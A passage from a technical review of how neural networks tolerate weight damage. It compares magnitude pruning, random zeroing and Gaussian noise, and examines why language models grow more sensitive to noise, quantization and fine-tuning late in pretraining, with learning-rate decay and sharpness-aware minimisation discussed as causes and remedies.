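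Chen and colleagues added noise with a fixed σ, so larger weights could account for some of the tolerance they measured. Jacobson and colleagues scaled the noise to the weights, so their gains are better evidence that training produced a more robust function.

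## Comparing the three on the same network

Removing half of a network's weights can be a small or large change, depending on which half is removed. It therefore helps to convert each perturbation strength into a relative perturbation size before comparing degradation curves for different kinds of damage. Differences in relative size explain much of the gap between random zeroing and magnitude pruning. The rest of the gap depends on which weights change and in which direction.

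### Matching the size of the changes

Zeroing a weight changes it by its full value, so the squared length of the total change is the sum of the squares of the removed weights. If S is this sum divided by the squared length of the original weight vector, the relative perturbation size is √S. Under random zeroing, S equals p on average.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines magnitude pruning as the choice of weights that makes S as small as possible for a given number of zeros. To calculate that minimum, suppose the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and measure them in standard deviations, so that their average square is 1. Pruning removes everything between −t and t, where t is the cut-off that puts a fraction p of the weights inside that range. If φ is the normal density, then

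S = ∫ w²φ(w) dw, from −t to t

The derivative of φ(w) is −wφ(w), so integration by parts turns this into the integral of φ, which is p, minus 2tφ(t):

S = p − 2tφ(t)

For the smallest half of the weights, t is 0.674 and φ(t) is 0.318, so S = 0.5 − 0.429 = 0.071. When pruning removes the largest weights instead, S is 1 minus the formula's value for the remaining weights. Removing the largest 5% leaves the weights within t = 1.96, which hold 0.95 − 0.229 = 0.721 of the squared length, so S = 0.279.

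Kuzmin, Nagel and colleagues (2023) used the same integral in *Pruning vs Quantization* to compare pruning with rounding. For normally distributed weights, they reported a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.6 decibels after removing the smallest 75%. That corresponds to S = 0.275, and the formula gives 0.276. Rounding every weight to four bits, which they count as needing the same storage, gave 19.1 decibels, or an S of about 0.012.

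Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ produces a mean squared change of σ² in each weight. If the weights have standard deviation s, the relative perturbation size is σ/s, so noise with σ = s√S matches the size of the perturbation from randomly deleting a fraction S of the weights. The table gives this σ in two units because some experiments scale their noise to the mean absolute weight.

| Weights removed | Share of squared length, S | Matching σ, in standard deviations of the weights | Matching σ, in mean absolute weights |
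|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest 50% | 7% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Smallest 80% | 35% | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Random 5% | 5% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Random 50% | 50% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Random 80% | 80% | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Largest 1% | 8% | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Largest 5% | 28% | 0.53 | 0.66 |

By this measure, pruning the smallest half of the weights is equivalent to deleting 7% of them at random, and the largest 1% matter more than the smallest half.

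The contrast is even wider in networks with more very large weights than a normal distribution would give. If the absolute values follow an exponential distribution, the largest fraction q of the weights accounts for q(1 + u + u²/2) of the squared length, where u = log(1/q). The largest 5% then account for 42%, and the smallest 80% for 22%.

### Why equal size doesn't mean equal damage

Zeroing weights shortens the weight vector to √(1 − S) of its original length, because each zeroed weight moves towards zero. Noise of the same size lengthens the vector to √(1 + S) of its original length. At S = 0.5, zeroing reduces the length to 71% and turns the vector by 45°, while noise increases the length to 122% and turns the vector by about 35°.

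Much of the harm from random deletion can come from the shortening it causes. In Senthil and Chaudhuri's recurrent networks, dividing the surviving weights by 1 − p recovered most of the accuracy lost to deletion, even though it increased the relative size of the weight change from √p to √(p/(1 − p)), or from 0.71 to 1 at p = 0.5.

Relative size does predict damage under some conditions. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, show that for small errors a language model's perplexity rises by approximately

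Σ αₗtₗ²

where tₗ is the relative perturbation size in layer l and αₗ is a constant for that layer. They estimated the constants by adding Gaussian noise to one layer at a time, at 15 noise levels, and used them to predict the effect of rounding. For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions were close above about three bits per weight but failed below that.

The theorem assumes that the loss curves about equally in every direction within a layer. It also requires either that the trained weights are at a minimum of the loss or that the errors average to zero, and the errors from zeroing weights don't average to zero. Even if these conditions held, pruning would soon exceed the range in which the predictions worked. Rounding normally distributed weights to the best eight values, the number three bits allow, gives an S of about 0.035, and removing the smallest half of the weights gives twice that.

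The size of the inputs matters too. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), the relative error in a layer's weights matches the error in its output only if the layer's inputs are equally strong in all directions. Language models with a few very large activations are far from meeting this condition. Orgad and colleagues also showed, using matched random controls, that some weights matter far more than others of similar size in the same layers.

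Weight changes designed to do harm are the extreme case. *Geometric algorithms for predicting resilience and recovering damage in neural networks* (2020) reports that one small change of this kind cut the accuracy of the image classifier VGG-11 from 91% to 13%.

Aizpurua, Singh and Orús (2026), in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models*, tested whether distance from the original weights predicts damage. They sorted the weights of each matrix into clusters, replaced every weight with its cluster's average, and then changed those averages in a single layer. A compressed Llama model with three billion weights had a perplexity of 12.3 before the change:

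| Change to one layer | Relative perturbation size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random averages that keep the original order | 0.62 | 12.5 |
| Random averages in random order | 3.10 | 21.0 |
| Original averages, randomly reassigned to clusters | 1.99 | 460 |

The third change was smaller than the second but did far more damage. Aizpurua and colleagues highlight a different pair, from Llama 3.1 8B, in which a change of size 2.3 gave a perplexity of 12.7 and a change of size 6.5 gave 1,159. That pair is weaker evidence because the larger change also did more damage.

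Across 28 changes to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, how well a change preserved the order of the weights, from most negative to most positive, and how much it altered their variance both predicted damage after controlling for how far the weights moved. One change kept the order but increased the variance 55-fold, and perplexity rose from 9.08 to 1,160. Restoring the original mean and variance brought perplexity back to 9.09.

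This suggests another advantage of magnitude pruning, which creates ties at zero but never reverses the order of two weights. Random zeroing moves large weights into the middle of the order, and noise swaps weights of similar size. But many of the changes that Aizpurua and colleagues tested had a larger norm than the layer's weight vector, so their results may not carry over to mild pruning or noise.

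### Five kinds of damage to sparse networks

Sulyok and colleagues made the most direct comparison, applying five kinds of damage to the same trained image classifiers without retraining them. Each classifier had three layers of 1,000 units with 1% of the possible connections, followed by a fully connected output layer. Units in the second and third layers therefore averaged about ten incoming connections.

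After each pass through the training data, the training program removed the weakest connections and added the same number of new ones. It placed them either at random or where a rule called CH3L3 predicted a connection was likely. Sulyok and colleagues trained networks both ways on four sets of small images: MNIST (digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and EMNIST Letters.

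The order of removal greatly affected accuracy on all four datasets. When the largest weights were removed first, accuracy fell very steeply, reaching its minimum with 1% to 5% of connections removed according to the paper's results, or 3% to 10% according to its discussion. Random removal lowered accuracy steadily from the start, to a minimum at about 80% removed. Removing the smallest weights first did serious damage only beyond about 80%.

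Much of this follows from the size of the changes. The weights had a nearly exponential tail, so the exponential figures above fit these networks better than those for a normal distribution. By the exponential figures, removing the smallest 80% of the weights changes the weights about as much as removing 22% at random. The remaining 20% hold nearly four-fifths of the squared length, so a steep decline after 80% is to be expected.

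Size can't explain everything, though. In total size, removing the largest 5% of weights matches removing about 42% at random, but accuracy was at or near its minimum after the first and still some way above it after the second. Some of the smallest weights were also unusually expendable because the program had added those connections in the last pass and had barely trained them.

Sulyok and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each layer's weights, with a standard deviation proportional to the layer's mean absolute weight. In a separate test, they divided each layer's range of weights into equal-width bins and shuffled the weights within each bin. Wider bins mix weights that differ more. Accuracy fell quickly in both tests. Shuffling did slightly more damage at first, but noise did more at higher strengths.

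The point where those two curves cross has no clear meaning, because the horizontal axis shows bin width for one and noise in units of mean weight size for the other. Stretching either scale would move the crossing. The eventual order is easier to explain, because completely shuffling weights with mean zero gives a relative perturbation size of about √2, or 1.41, the most shuffling can produce, whereas noise can grow without limit.

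The type of damage determined which training method produced more robust networks. Networks with randomly placed connections were more robust to removal of the smallest weights on all four datasets. Networks trained with CH3L3 were slightly more robust to removal of randomly chosen weights on three datasets and about equally robust on EMNIST Letters.

Sulyok and colleagues suggest that this is because random placement produced more medium to large weights, roughly 0.2 to 1. Removing the smallest weights keeps these, while random removal deletes some of them. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the weight distribution directly.

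The paper's results and discussion sections are inconsistent about noise. In the results, the CH3L3 networks are slightly but noticeably more resistant on every dataset, but in the discussion, the networks with randomly placed connections have the advantage. The noise experiment therefore doesn't support a conclusion about which training method is better. The sections also differ on shuffling, with CH3L3 ahead on two datasets in the results and three in the discussion.

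### Easy and hard tasks

Jankowski and colleagues found that their networks trained on an easy task tolerated pruning and noise better than those trained on a hard one. On MNIST, the easy task was to tell 0 from 7 and the hard task was to tell 7 from 9. They trained 100 networks for each task from different initial weights, each with one hidden layer of 64 units. The noise was uniform between −a and a.

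They also tested the networks after replacing every positive weight with +1 and every negative weight with −1. The easy-task networks still worked fairly well, but the hard-task networks fell to nearly random guessing. Three kinds of damage improved accuracy when applied before this replacement: pruning the smallest weights, flipping the signs of some of them, and adding a moderate amount of noise.

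For example, a single unit may have five inputs, all equal to 1, and one weight larger in magnitude than the other four combined. Replacing each weight with its sign gives all five equal influence on the output.

| Treatment | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.60 |
| Signs only | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
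| Prune the four smallest, then take signs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip the two smallest, then take signs | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Add noise with a = 0.5, then take signs (average) | 1 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.24 | 0.20 |

The averages in the last row follow from the probability that a weight is positive after noise is added. If a weight w lies between −a and a, that probability is (a + w)/(2a), so its sign averages w/a. A weight outside that range always keeps its sign. On average, noise therefore restores the relative sizes of the small weights, which taking signs had erased.

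Any single draw is still random. In this example, the total has the right sign in only 52% of draws, though it never does without noise. More of the randomness averages out in a unit with hundreds of inputs.

The calculation also explains why moderate noise works best. If a is much smaller than most weights, almost every sign stays the same and accuracy does not improve. If a is much larger, w/a is close to zero for every weight, and the signs are nearly random. Accuracy did peak between these extremes, and approached random guessing when the noise far exceeded the weights' standard deviation. Jankowski and colleagues compare the effect to stochastic resonance, in which a moderate amount of noise helps a system respond to a weak signal.

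A variant of the test multiplied each of the smallest weights by a random number between −a and a, which gave its sign a 50% chance of flipping whatever the value of a. When this was applied to the smallest 70% of weights, the hard-task networks whose weights had been reduced to signs improved, then stayed on a broad plateau as a increased. When it was applied to the smallest 90%, accuracy fell in all the networks because important weights were now among those affected.

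Without the reduction to signs, both kinds of network only lost accuracy as the noise grew, so these results don't show that noise improves an ordinary trained network. Jankowski and colleagues also caution that the gain from flipping the smallest weights doesn't mean those weights are the most important. In the example, flipping two of them helps only because the flipped weights then cancel the other two.

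Shuffling the weights gave further evidence that signs matter more than exact values in easy tasks. When Jankowski and colleagues shuffled the positive and negative weights separately, keeping the sign at each position, accuracy on the easy task barely changed. Shuffling without regard to sign reduced it to chance. Across all pairs of digits, the accuracy lost from the sign-preserving shuffle had a correlation of 0.96 with the accuracy lost from replacing weights with their signs. Harder pairs generally lost more, and accuracy on 1 and 7 fell to about 50% when weights were replaced with their signs.

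### What slopes, flat stretches and cliffs mean

Average accuracy can fall steadily under random zeroing even if each network's accuracy drops suddenly. Suppose ten networks each drop from 90% accuracy to 10% at a single point, and those points are evenly spread between 10% and 90% of weights removed. Their average accuracy falls almost in a straight line. The removal curves from Sulyok and colleagues are averages over 32 networks, so individual networks might decline less smoothly than the curves.

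A median can make gradual failure across a group of networks look sudden. If the networks fail one by one over a wide range of damage levels, the median stays high until half have failed, then drops at once. Jankowski and colleagues plot medians over 100 networks, so the spread between networks matters as much as the median when judging how sharp a change is.

A flat stretch shows that one kind of damage, up to a certain strength, hardly changes one score. It doesn't show that the removed weights do nothing, since the remaining weights may be able to compensate for their loss. It also doesn't show that the loss function is flat, as the basins under Gaussian noise illustrate.

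The choice of horizontal axis can also create a flat stretch. If a network's loss rises exactly in proportion to S, plotting it against the share of weights removed gives a straight line under random zeroing. Under magnitude pruning, the same plot gives a curve that is flat and then steep, because S grows slowly at first. Plotting the loss against S would give the same straight line for both. A flat stretch that remains when the loss is plotted against S is better evidence that the network tolerates that kind of damage unusually well.

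A cliff is the collapse of a score within a narrow range of strengths, and an engineer can avoid it by staying well below that range. It can result from a score that marks answers right or wrong, from the failure of one critical layer, or from the rapid growth of S near the end of magnitude pruning. Recording the loss alongside accuracy and damaging one layer at a time can help separate these causes.

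A stronger perturbation doesn't always do more damage. When Jankowski and colleagues flipped the signs of weights in the layer of the language model DistilBERT that encodes word positions, performance fell and then recovered as the share of flipped signs approached 100%, which a test that stopped halfway would have missed. They attribute the recovery to the model's skip connections and normalisation.

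### Is a cliff a phase transition?

Several papers compare the collapse of a damaged network to a phase transition, such as water freezing. The usual model is percolation, in which removing random links eventually breaks a connected network into isolated pieces. A phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. In finite systems the change is smooth, but it becomes sharper as the system grows, and curves for different sizes follow predictable scaling laws. One steep curve from networks of a single size is therefore not enough to establish a phase transition.

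Sulyok and colleagues mention percolation only as an analogy, and their results show its limits. Deleting 80% of the connections at random reduced accuracy to its minimum, while deleting the smallest 80% left it nearly intact. Both methods leave the same number of connections, so that number can't explain the collapse. Jankowski and colleagues describe a sharp phase transition when they prune networks trained on hard tasks and then reduce the remaining weights to their signs. They found similar trends with 32, 64 and 128 hidden units, but did not test whether the transition followed a scaling law.

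In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) fitted power laws to the decline in accuracy near the collapse. They pruned small image classifiers in 5,000 steps, smallest weights first, and retrained after each step. The fully connected networks collapsed when about 1% of the connections remained. In one of these networks, random variation prevented a reliable estimate of the power law. They also report that without retraining, a rapid fall in performance obscures the critical behaviour, so their result doesn't apply to the immediate effect of damage.

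Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley ran a more demanding test in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026). They trained small digit classifiers on between 10,000 and 60,000 images and removed random units at test time, averaging over 20 training runs and 100 random removals per network. For networks trained with 10% dropout, the loss curves for different amounts of training data crossed when about 60% of the units were removed. More training data reduced the loss when fewer units than that were removed, but increased it when more were.

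Rescaling the horizontal axis according to the amount of data made the curves nearly coincide, as they should at a phase transition. Accuracy dropped too gradually to locate the critical point from the accuracy curves alone.

The evidence is still limited. "Size" in this test means the number of training images, not the size of the network. The rescaling depends on the logarithm of that number, so going from 10,000 to 60,000 images changes the scaling factor by only about 25%, which makes it easier for the curves to coincide by chance. Even the best fit had a reduced chi-squared of 26.6, whereas a value near 1 would mean the curves agreed to within measurement error. A different kind of phase transition also fitted the data, though less well on average.

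The curves may also cross simply because networks trained on more data are more confident. The loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so greater confidence would lower the loss while most answers were right and raise it once many were wrong, with or without a phase transition. Pan and colleagues could check this by rescaling each network's outputs to the same typical confidence before comparing the curves.

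## Why sensitivity grows during pretraining

The same noise can harm a language model more late in pretraining than earlier, even though the later checkpoint is the better model. Some researchers attribute this to the growing amount of training data, and others to learning-rate decay, the planned reduction of the training step size, usually towards the end of training. Experiments that vary the learning-rate schedule suggest that decay is the larger cause, although more data also seems to make very small models more sensitive.

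### The same noise at different token budgets

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They used a separate run for each token budget, raising the learning rate to the same peak and then lowering it to zero along a cosine curve. They then added Gaussian noise to the finished models and measured perplexity on unseen web text. The noise in each layer was proportional to the spread of that layer's random weights before training, so models trained for longer did not get more noise.

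For a given amount of noise, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of training tokens. The undamaged models also kept improving, so perplexity after adding noise fell at first, while the models improved faster than their sensitivity grew, and later rose. With stronger noise, it began to rise after fewer tokens.

Using the rise in perplexity to measure sensitivity probably understates how much sensitivity grew. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the same rise in loss increases perplexity less in a model with a lower loss. If noise adds 0.1 to the loss, perplexity rises by 3.5 in a model whose loss was 3.5, but only by 2.9 in a model whose loss was 3.3.

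Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the weights moved about the same distance regardless of how long the model had been pretrained, but models pretrained for longer lost more of their performance on web text. Springer and colleagues call this growing fragility "progressive sensitivity". When it outweighs the benefit of further pretraining, they call the result "catastrophic overtraining".

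They fine-tuned several checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. The checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens was better than the one from 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Its scores were then no better than those of a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

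The effect didn't appear in a 7-billion-weight model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight. The 1-billion-weight model began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per weight. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, the larger model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to reach the same point.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoint had been trained on more data and was taken at a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues note this, and they decayed the learning rate to zero for all their small models to remove the difference.

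### A model in which sensitivity has to grow

To show how more training could cause this, Springer and colleagues analysed a linear network with two weight matrices, W₁ and W₂, trained to make the product W₁W₂ equal a target matrix. If the weights start small, the network learns the target's components one at a time, strongest first.

Learning a component of strength s removes s² from the squared error, but it also makes both matrices larger. Each matrix multiplies the noise in the other, so larger matrices amplify the noise. If the matrices are d × d and the noise has standard deviation γ, the component adds 2dγ²s to the average error. The total change is therefore

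s(2dγ² − s)

This is negative for strong components and positive for weak ones. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the threshold 2dγ² is 0.5:

| Strength of the component, s | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in error without noise | −16 | −4 | −1 | −0.16 | −0.04 |
| Extra error from amplified noise | +2 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Change in error with noise | −14 | −3 | −0.5 | +0.04 | +0.06 |

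The undamaged network improves at every step, but the noisy one starts to get worse at the fourth. Doubling the noise raises the threshold to 2, and the noisy network stops improving after the first component. This reproduces the U-shape and the earlier turning point under stronger noise.

The analysis treats training as a continuous process with infinitely small steps, so there is no learning rate to decay. It proves that sensitivity can grow without learning rate decay in a network this simple. It doesn't show that the same happens in a language model, which learns many things at once and is trained with a penalty on large weights that limits their growth.

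### When the weights change size

Springer and colleagues scaled the noise to the initial weights, so if the weights grew during pretraining, the noise was smaller relative to them at later checkpoints. If the weights shrank, the noise was relatively larger, which could account for some of the growth in sensitivity.

Watts and colleagues avoided the problem by scaling the noise to the current length of each layer's weight vector, so every checkpoint had the same relative perturbation size, between 0.009 and 0.025. They compared ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains against worst-case weight changes. The noise harmed the ordinarily trained models more, and the gap was widest at the largest token budgets. The growth in sensitivity therefore doesn't seem to depend on the choice of scale.

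However, they tuned the peak learning rate for each token budget to get the best undamaged model. For models with 60 million weights, the tuned rate fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. They also found that lower peak rates make models more sensitive, so some of the apparent effect of data in these runs could come from the lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues used one peak rate throughout, so their result doesn't have this weakness.

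### The edge of stability

The learning rate limits how sharply the loss can curve around the weights. Suppose a network has one weight and the loss is ½hw², with its minimum at w = 0 and curvature h. Each training step subtracts the learning rate η times the slope hw, so the new weight is

w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires the curvature h to be below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so it jumps across the minimum but gets closer. At 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so it jumps across and ends up further away.

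In a network with many weights, the limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature in the sharpest direction. This eigenvalue tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Cohen and colleagues described this regime, called the edge of stability, in 2021. Halving the learning rate doubles the limit, so the network can then move into sharply curved regions that the higher learning rate had kept it out of.

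Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, use this to explain progressive sensitivity. They urge caution because the clearest results are for plain gradient descent on all the training data at once, whereas language models train on small random batches, usually process each text once, and use optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight.

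The average damage from weak Gaussian noise depends on the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. In a network with millions of eigenvalues, a rise in the largest one alone would hardly change that sum. The explanation therefore needs evidence that decay raises curvature in many directions, which the edge of stability doesn't guarantee.

### Flat at a constant rate, rising at decay

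Some recent language models keep the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lower it only near the end, which makes it easier to separate the effect of training data from that of learning-rate decay. Sensitivity should grow throughout the constant phase if data causes it, but mostly at the end if decay does.

Rofin and colleagues tested checkpoints from five models, two of which, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, had such a schedule. They added noise with σ = 0.00001 to every weight and measured the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the noisy and original models. For SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, the divergence stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. They could also calculate the largest Hessian eigenvalue for a model with only 14 million weights, and it closely tracked the divergence throughout pretraining.

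This noise is a hundred times weaker than the weakest noise in Chen and colleagues' coding test, and even that noise left the score almost unchanged. The effect of such weak noise reflects the curvature of the loss very close to the trained weights, not how much noise it takes to ruin the model.

Rofin and colleagues found more direct evidence of harm by fine-tuning successive checkpoints for 500 steps at fixed learning rates. At high rates, the amount of general ability SmolLM3 lost jumped at the same point as the divergence. The model's internal activations also moved further from their original directions when fine-tuning started from a checkpoint after the decay.

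Quantization, which rounds weights to fewer bits, provides a separate test. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) quantized hundreds of checkpoints from public models with up to 32 billion weights and measured the percentage rise in loss. Rounding errors aren't random draws, and the main method they used adjusts some weights to compensate for errors in others. But quantization usually sets its step size from the weights, so it avoids the problem of a fixed σ.

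SmolLM3's quantization error rose quickly at the start of training, changed little over about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, and rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. By then the model had been trained on more than 3,000 tokens per weight, a higher ratio than OLMo-1B's when it began to decline. A high ratio of data to weights is evidently not enough to make a model sensitive to rounding.

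In the OLMo 2 models, the error rose gradually during a long cosine decay of the learning rate, then sharply during a short, steep one. The steep decay used different, higher-quality training data, so the learning-rate schedule may not explain all of the sharp rise. Two other public models, Apertus and Amber, were less regular. Apertus had large, fluctuating errors from the beginning, and Amber's error rose suddenly for reasons that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could not identify. Even in these two, the error increased as the learning rate fell.

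### Separating data from decay

Public checkpoints show only that sensitivity grows while the learning rate decays. To test whether decay is the cause, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate and started separate decays from it at several points between 12 billion and 82 billion tokens. The decayed versions had much higher quantization errors than the undecayed model they came from. This is experimental evidence that decay causes the sensitivity, at least to rounding in small models.

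The errors after decay were also similar at every token budget, up to 100 billion tokens. The error rose slightly during the constant phase, so the amount of data had some effect. In a smaller model of 70 million weights, the error after decay grew with the number of tokens, but more slowly than in models trained on a cosine schedule.

In the 160-million-parameter model, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose for a time while the learning rate was constant, but the trace stayed stable. When the learning rate decayed, all of the 25 largest eigenvalues rose and the trace jumped. This links the edge of stability, which concerns the largest eigenvalue, to random noise, whose average effect on the loss depends mainly on the trace.

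The controlled runs by Springer and colleagues can't separate the effect of more data from that of learning rate decay, because the learning rate decayed to zero in every run. The longer runs also had far more training at low rates, because a cosine decay stretches with the length of the run. On their schedule, each model spent roughly the last 18% of its training below a tenth of the peak rate, or about 0.7 billion tokens in the shortest run and 24 billion in the longest.

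This could explain why quantization error grew with data on cosine schedules but hardly at all in the 160-million-parameter model with a separate decay phase. The test isn't conclusive, because it is unclear how the length of the decay phase varied between token budgets. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues give it as both 1,900 steps and 10% of training, which would be 19,000 steps for their longest run.

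Model size may matter too. The 30-million-weight model that Springer and colleagues studied most closely was trained on more than 4,000 tokens per weight in its longest run, against about 625 for the 160-million-weight model. Training on so many tokens per weight may increase the sensitivity that appears once the learning rate falls, even if it has little effect while the rate stays high. Testing this would require applying the same learning-rate decay, over the same number of tokens, after constant-rate phases of very different lengths.

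Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot claim causality, and their attempt to test for it directly did not show it. They trained a late SmolLM3 checkpoint for another 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the learning rate falling to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sensitivity to noise was similar in both runs and seemed to decrease slightly.

They suspect that the run was too short and that switching to different training data disturbed the result. Both explanations are plausible, and 2,000 steps is tiny next to the 3.8 million the model had already completed. Still, the result means that a falling learning rate doesn't immediately make a large model more sensitive. The best causal evidence comes from the smaller models.

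Weight size seems unlikely to explain the growth in sensitivity. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared the standard optimiser, AdamW, with a variant that changed the length of the weight vector and reduced a late surge in the gradients, and found almost identical quantization error.

### Changing the training recipe

If curvature makes a model fragile, training that limits curvature should make it less fragile. Watts and colleagues tested this with models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights, trained on up to 192 billion tokens. They changed the optimiser, the peak learning rate or the length of its decay, then compared the damage from noise, 4-bit quantization and fine-tuning.

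SAM used the same learning rates as ordinary training, so the learning-rate schedule can't explain any advantage. For the 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantization raised the loss by 0.14 after ordinary training and by 0.08 after SAM. At the largest token budgets, SAM reduced this increase by a factor of two to three. Weight noise also did less harm after SAM than after ordinary training.

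Fine-tuning on computer code raised the loss on text like the pretraining data by 0.5 in an ordinary model that had seen 192 billion tokens, and by 0.1 in a SAM model that had learned the code equally well. SAM models also forgot less than ordinary models that had the same loss before fine-tuning, so SAM doesn't work merely by slowing training and leaving the model at an earlier, less sensitive stage.

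Higher peak learning rates and shorter decays also reduced the damage from noise, quantization and fine-tuning, without SAM. The best settings for the undamaged model were not the best for a model that someone would later change:

| Setting (60-million model, 192 billion tokens) | Best for the undamaged model | Least forgetting after fine-tuning on code |
|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.003, the highest tried |
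| Share of training spent on decay | 20% | 5%, the shortest tried |

These experiments produced large differences in sensitivity with the same amount of data, so token count can't be the whole explanation. Learning-rate decay can't be either, because SAM succeeded at an unchanged learning rate. Decay seems to matter because it lets ordinary training settle in sharply curved regions, and an optimiser that avoids those regions can reduce the harm.

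Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found the same benefit from higher peak learning rates. In one comparison, peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar loss before quantization, but 0.003 gave lower loss afterward. They saw the same pattern in a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model trained on 300 billion tokens. At low rates, the rounded weights were closer to the originals but the loss was higher, so the greater damage came from a steeper loss rather than larger rounding errors.

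Averaging several checkpoints can also limit the damage. It cancels some of the random movement of the weights during training, which is also part of what learning-rate decay does. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues averaged the latest five checkpoints of a model trained at a constant learning rate. The averaged model was worse than the versions with learning-rate decay before quantization, but better than all of them after quantization to three bits.

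Later training can also make a model less sensitive. After SmolLM3's main pretraining, its quantization error fell when its developers trained it on longer texts, rose sharply in a stage focused on reasoning, and fell again during two rounds of fine-tuning. Sensitivity depends on how a model was trained most recently rather than simply accumulating.

### A test on a model with a billion weights

Because SAM takes a lot of computation, Watts and colleagues tried using it only while the learning rate was decaying. In a small model whose learning rate decayed for 10% of training, this kept much of SAM's benefit and added only about 10% to total computation.

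They then took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell. One version used AdamW and the other used SAM. The SAM version was slightly worse on average across ten benchmarks, but it lost less when they rounded its weights to four bits:

| Version | Average, original | Average, 4 bits | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, 4 bits |
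|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 43.2 | 38.9 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| SAM | 42.9 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |

SAM reduced the loss in score by 40%, measured from the AdamW version's original score of 43.2. Most of that improvement came from GSM8K, a mathematics test. Across the other nine tests, the reduction was about 17%, and on DROP, a reading test, the SAM version did worse than the AdamW version after rounding. GSM8K may be unusually sensitive to small improvements in robustness, since one wrong step can spoil an answer.

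Compared with AdamW at the same fine-tuning loss, SAM reduced the drop in average benchmark score by 31% on MetaMath and 22% on StackMathQA (both mathematics), and by 35% on Tülu 3 (instructions). It didn't help on MusicPile (texts about music). Watts and colleagues say so in their conclusion, but their results section describes the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets.

MusicPile was one of the two datasets on which SAM helped the smaller models most. The reversal shows that lower average curvature doesn't protect a model against every kind of fine-tuning, since each dataset moves the weights in its own direction. The billion-weight test also compared only one model of each type and didn't include Gaussian noise.

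### How much curvature explains

Watts and colleagues checked the second-order approximation on 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code, using the actual direction and distance of each change in the weights. Curvature in that direction grew with the number of pretraining tokens, though more slowly in models trained with SAM. It was also lower in models trained at higher peak learning rates.

The curvature-based prediction usually exceeded the actual damage. It was close for models trained on little data and for gentle fine-tuning, but the overestimate grew with more training data or stronger fine-tuning. Measured curvature therefore overstates how much more fragile to fine-tuning these models became with more pretraining. The prediction was more accurate for models trained with SAM or at high peak learning rates, as one would expect if their loss changes more smoothly around the trained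 weights.

Springer and colleagues found the opposite in their 30-million-weight models. After fine-tuning on news articles, the actual loss was well above the prediction. It was also higher than predicted under strong Gaussian noise, as in Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 test. The two fine-tuning studies used different data and models, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

Springer and colleagues conclude that longer training changes the curvature at the trained weights and also makes the loss further away steeper than that curvature would suggest. A measurement with very weak noise, such as the one by Rofin and colleagues, can show when the curvature starts to rise. It would miss the extra steepness further away, so it can't show how much noise a model will withstand.

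### Random zeroing and magnitude pruning

The evidence that sensitivity grows comes from Gaussian noise, quantization and fine-tuning. None of these four papers tests whether later checkpoints are also more sensitive to deleted weights. Springer et al. and Watts et al. both leave pruning to future work.

Decay could raise the curvature for some weights more than for others, and the damage from random deletion, magnitude pruning and Gaussian noise would then grow by different factors. If every curvature doubled and the weights stayed the same, the second-order approximation would predict twice the damage from all three at a minimum of the loss.

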